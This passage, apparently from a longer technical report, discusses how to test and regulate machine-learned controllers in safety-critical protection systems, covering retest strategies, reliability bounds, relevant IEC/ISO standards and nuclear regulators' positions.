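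A controller that keeps learning in service changes all the time. Its developers would have to show that every possible change is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

### Whether a small update justifies a partial retest

The main argument for a partial retest is that full revalidation delays repairs. If developers know that a model misreads a certain sensor fault, keeping that model in service for months while they repeat every test may be more dangerous than deploying a lightly tested update. The old model's record also has some value, and Salako and Zhao cite methods for carrying over confidence when there is evidence that a new system improves on the one it replaces.

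Replaying demands through both models is one way to use the old record. The new model can fail only where the old one failed or where the two respond differently, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of different responses

Suppose the old model passed 3,000 random runs, and the old and new models then responded identically to another 3,000 random demands. With at least 90 percent confidence, the old model's failure rate and the rate at which the two models differ are both below 1 in 1,000, so the new model's failure rate is below 1 in 500. The replay needs as many runs as a new test would, but nobody has to decide which response is correct. This saves work because, as Adelard notes, a person often has to review each test case.

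Replay suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to trip. It works less well for a controller that sends continuous commands, because a retrained model will rarely produce exactly the same numbers. Small differences can build up until the plant is in a state the recording doesn't cover.

The argument against partial retests is that nobody can tell which updates are small. Adelard explains that retraining affects a model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it previously handled correctly, and that predicting the effect is infeasible for all but the simplest models. Testing only the repaired case and similar cases would miss new errors elsewhere. If developers added the repaired case to the training data, passing it again also proves little.

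A partial retest seems harder to defend for the model itself than for the protection around it, so any claim about the model's failure rate should rest on new runs or a full replay. If the monitor, the fallback and their sensors are unchanged, their results from tests with worst-case commands should still apply.

### What regulators and standards ask

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Edition 2 is current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for Edition 3. IEC (2025) circulated a draft of part 1 for a vote in February 2025.

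The scope of that draft, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, divides AI software into three classes. Roughly, existing safety standards can cover class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified an adequate set of methods for class III. The draft applies to class I, and to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions class III only in a note about the hardware that runs such software.

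That other document builds on ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. According to BSI, the new series has the same scope. In April 2026, ISO/IEC was still collecting comments on a committee draft of the part containing examples, so the route for class II software was not yet complete.

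ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers unsafe behaviour in road vehicles caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Adelard's summary describes it as a set of properties that a manufacturer can use to build a safety argument.

The three nuclear regulators set out principles in their joint paper. They recommend the simplest suitable technology, limits on what the AI can output, and independent layers of defence. They place AI-optimised protection algorithms in their most demanding category, where either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must handle its failure.

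ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a British trial of two proposed uses of AI to analyse images. ONR found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR (2026) then announced that the project had shown that a wider range of AI uses could be pursued safely within the same framework. That conclusion goes well beyond the two concepts in the trial, and it is weak evidence about automatic protection. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international trial that also concerned plant monitoring.

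The US NRC reviewed its regulatory framework and listed eight categories of potential gaps. One is initial test programmes that may omit AI, and another includes periodic testing and surveillance. A plant might therefore complete every required test without testing its AI component. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the review found the existing guides for safety-related software adequate for AI, though they may need complementary guidance.

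| Document | Does it bind? | Does it address several faults at once? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Only where a law, regulator or contract requires it | Partly: the Edition 3 draft of part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No, it is a technical report | Not in its published scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Only where a law, regulator or contract requires it | Not in Adelard's summary, which lists types of error but no combinations |
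| Joint nuclear regulators' paper | No, it is neither a requirement nor guidance | Partly: common-cause failure, redundancy and diversity, but not two unrelated faults |
| ONR's 2026 trial report | No, it is not a formal regulatory position | Not among its main outcomes |

The binding nuclear rules mostly apply to any technology. ONR states that AI is subject to the same regulatory principles as everything else. In the United States, a learned component in a reactor's protection system would have to meet the single-failure criterion, which by definition does not cover two independent faults. The rules therefore already had a gap for coincident faults, and it extends to learned components.

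### Whether to admit learned parts into protection

None of these documents bans learned components from protection outright, but several give reasons to keep them out. The joint paper argues that a safety system should be simple enough for engineers to understand how it can fail. The three regulators add that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component in a system. Adelard considers it currently infeasible for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software. It also notes that if engineers could specify the right response to every input, they could probably write ordinary software to produce it.

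People who would allow machine-learned components start from the risk of the whole system. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and Adelard accepts that AI may sometimes remove more risk than it adds. On this view, developers should claim only the reliability that their evidence supports and rely on other equipment for the remaining protection. Similarly, the conventional software at Sizewell B had a modest reliability target and was backed by hardwired protection. ONR also suggests extra protective measures during early operation, until operators better understand the new system's risks.

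The 3/n bound works for any system, learned or not, but it is only as good as the match between the test runs and real demands. Adelard explains that this match is difficult to achieve for AI because the range of possible inputs is vast, and because plant faults and sensor failures, the conditions in which protection matters most, make up a tiny fraction of real data. The bound is therefore compatible with the regulators' statement that no method exists.

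A modest claim is much easier to support. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean runs. Suppose the learned part is backed up by a conventional trip that fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100,000 demands. But if half of the conventional trip's failures come from a sensor that the learned part also uses, both fail together about once in 2,000 demands, roughly fifty times as often. The learned part's own test record would not show this, so testers have to inject faults into whatever the two share.

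Designers can also let the learned part order a protection action but never block one. If it misses a hazard, the conventional protection works as before. The main new risk is needless action. Testers can bound its rate in a similar way, since three years of representative operation without a needless trip gives a 95 percent upper bound of about one a year. This arrangement answers much of the case for keeping learned parts out, but it doesn't help where only a learned part can recognise the hazard, such as a pedestrian in a car's path.
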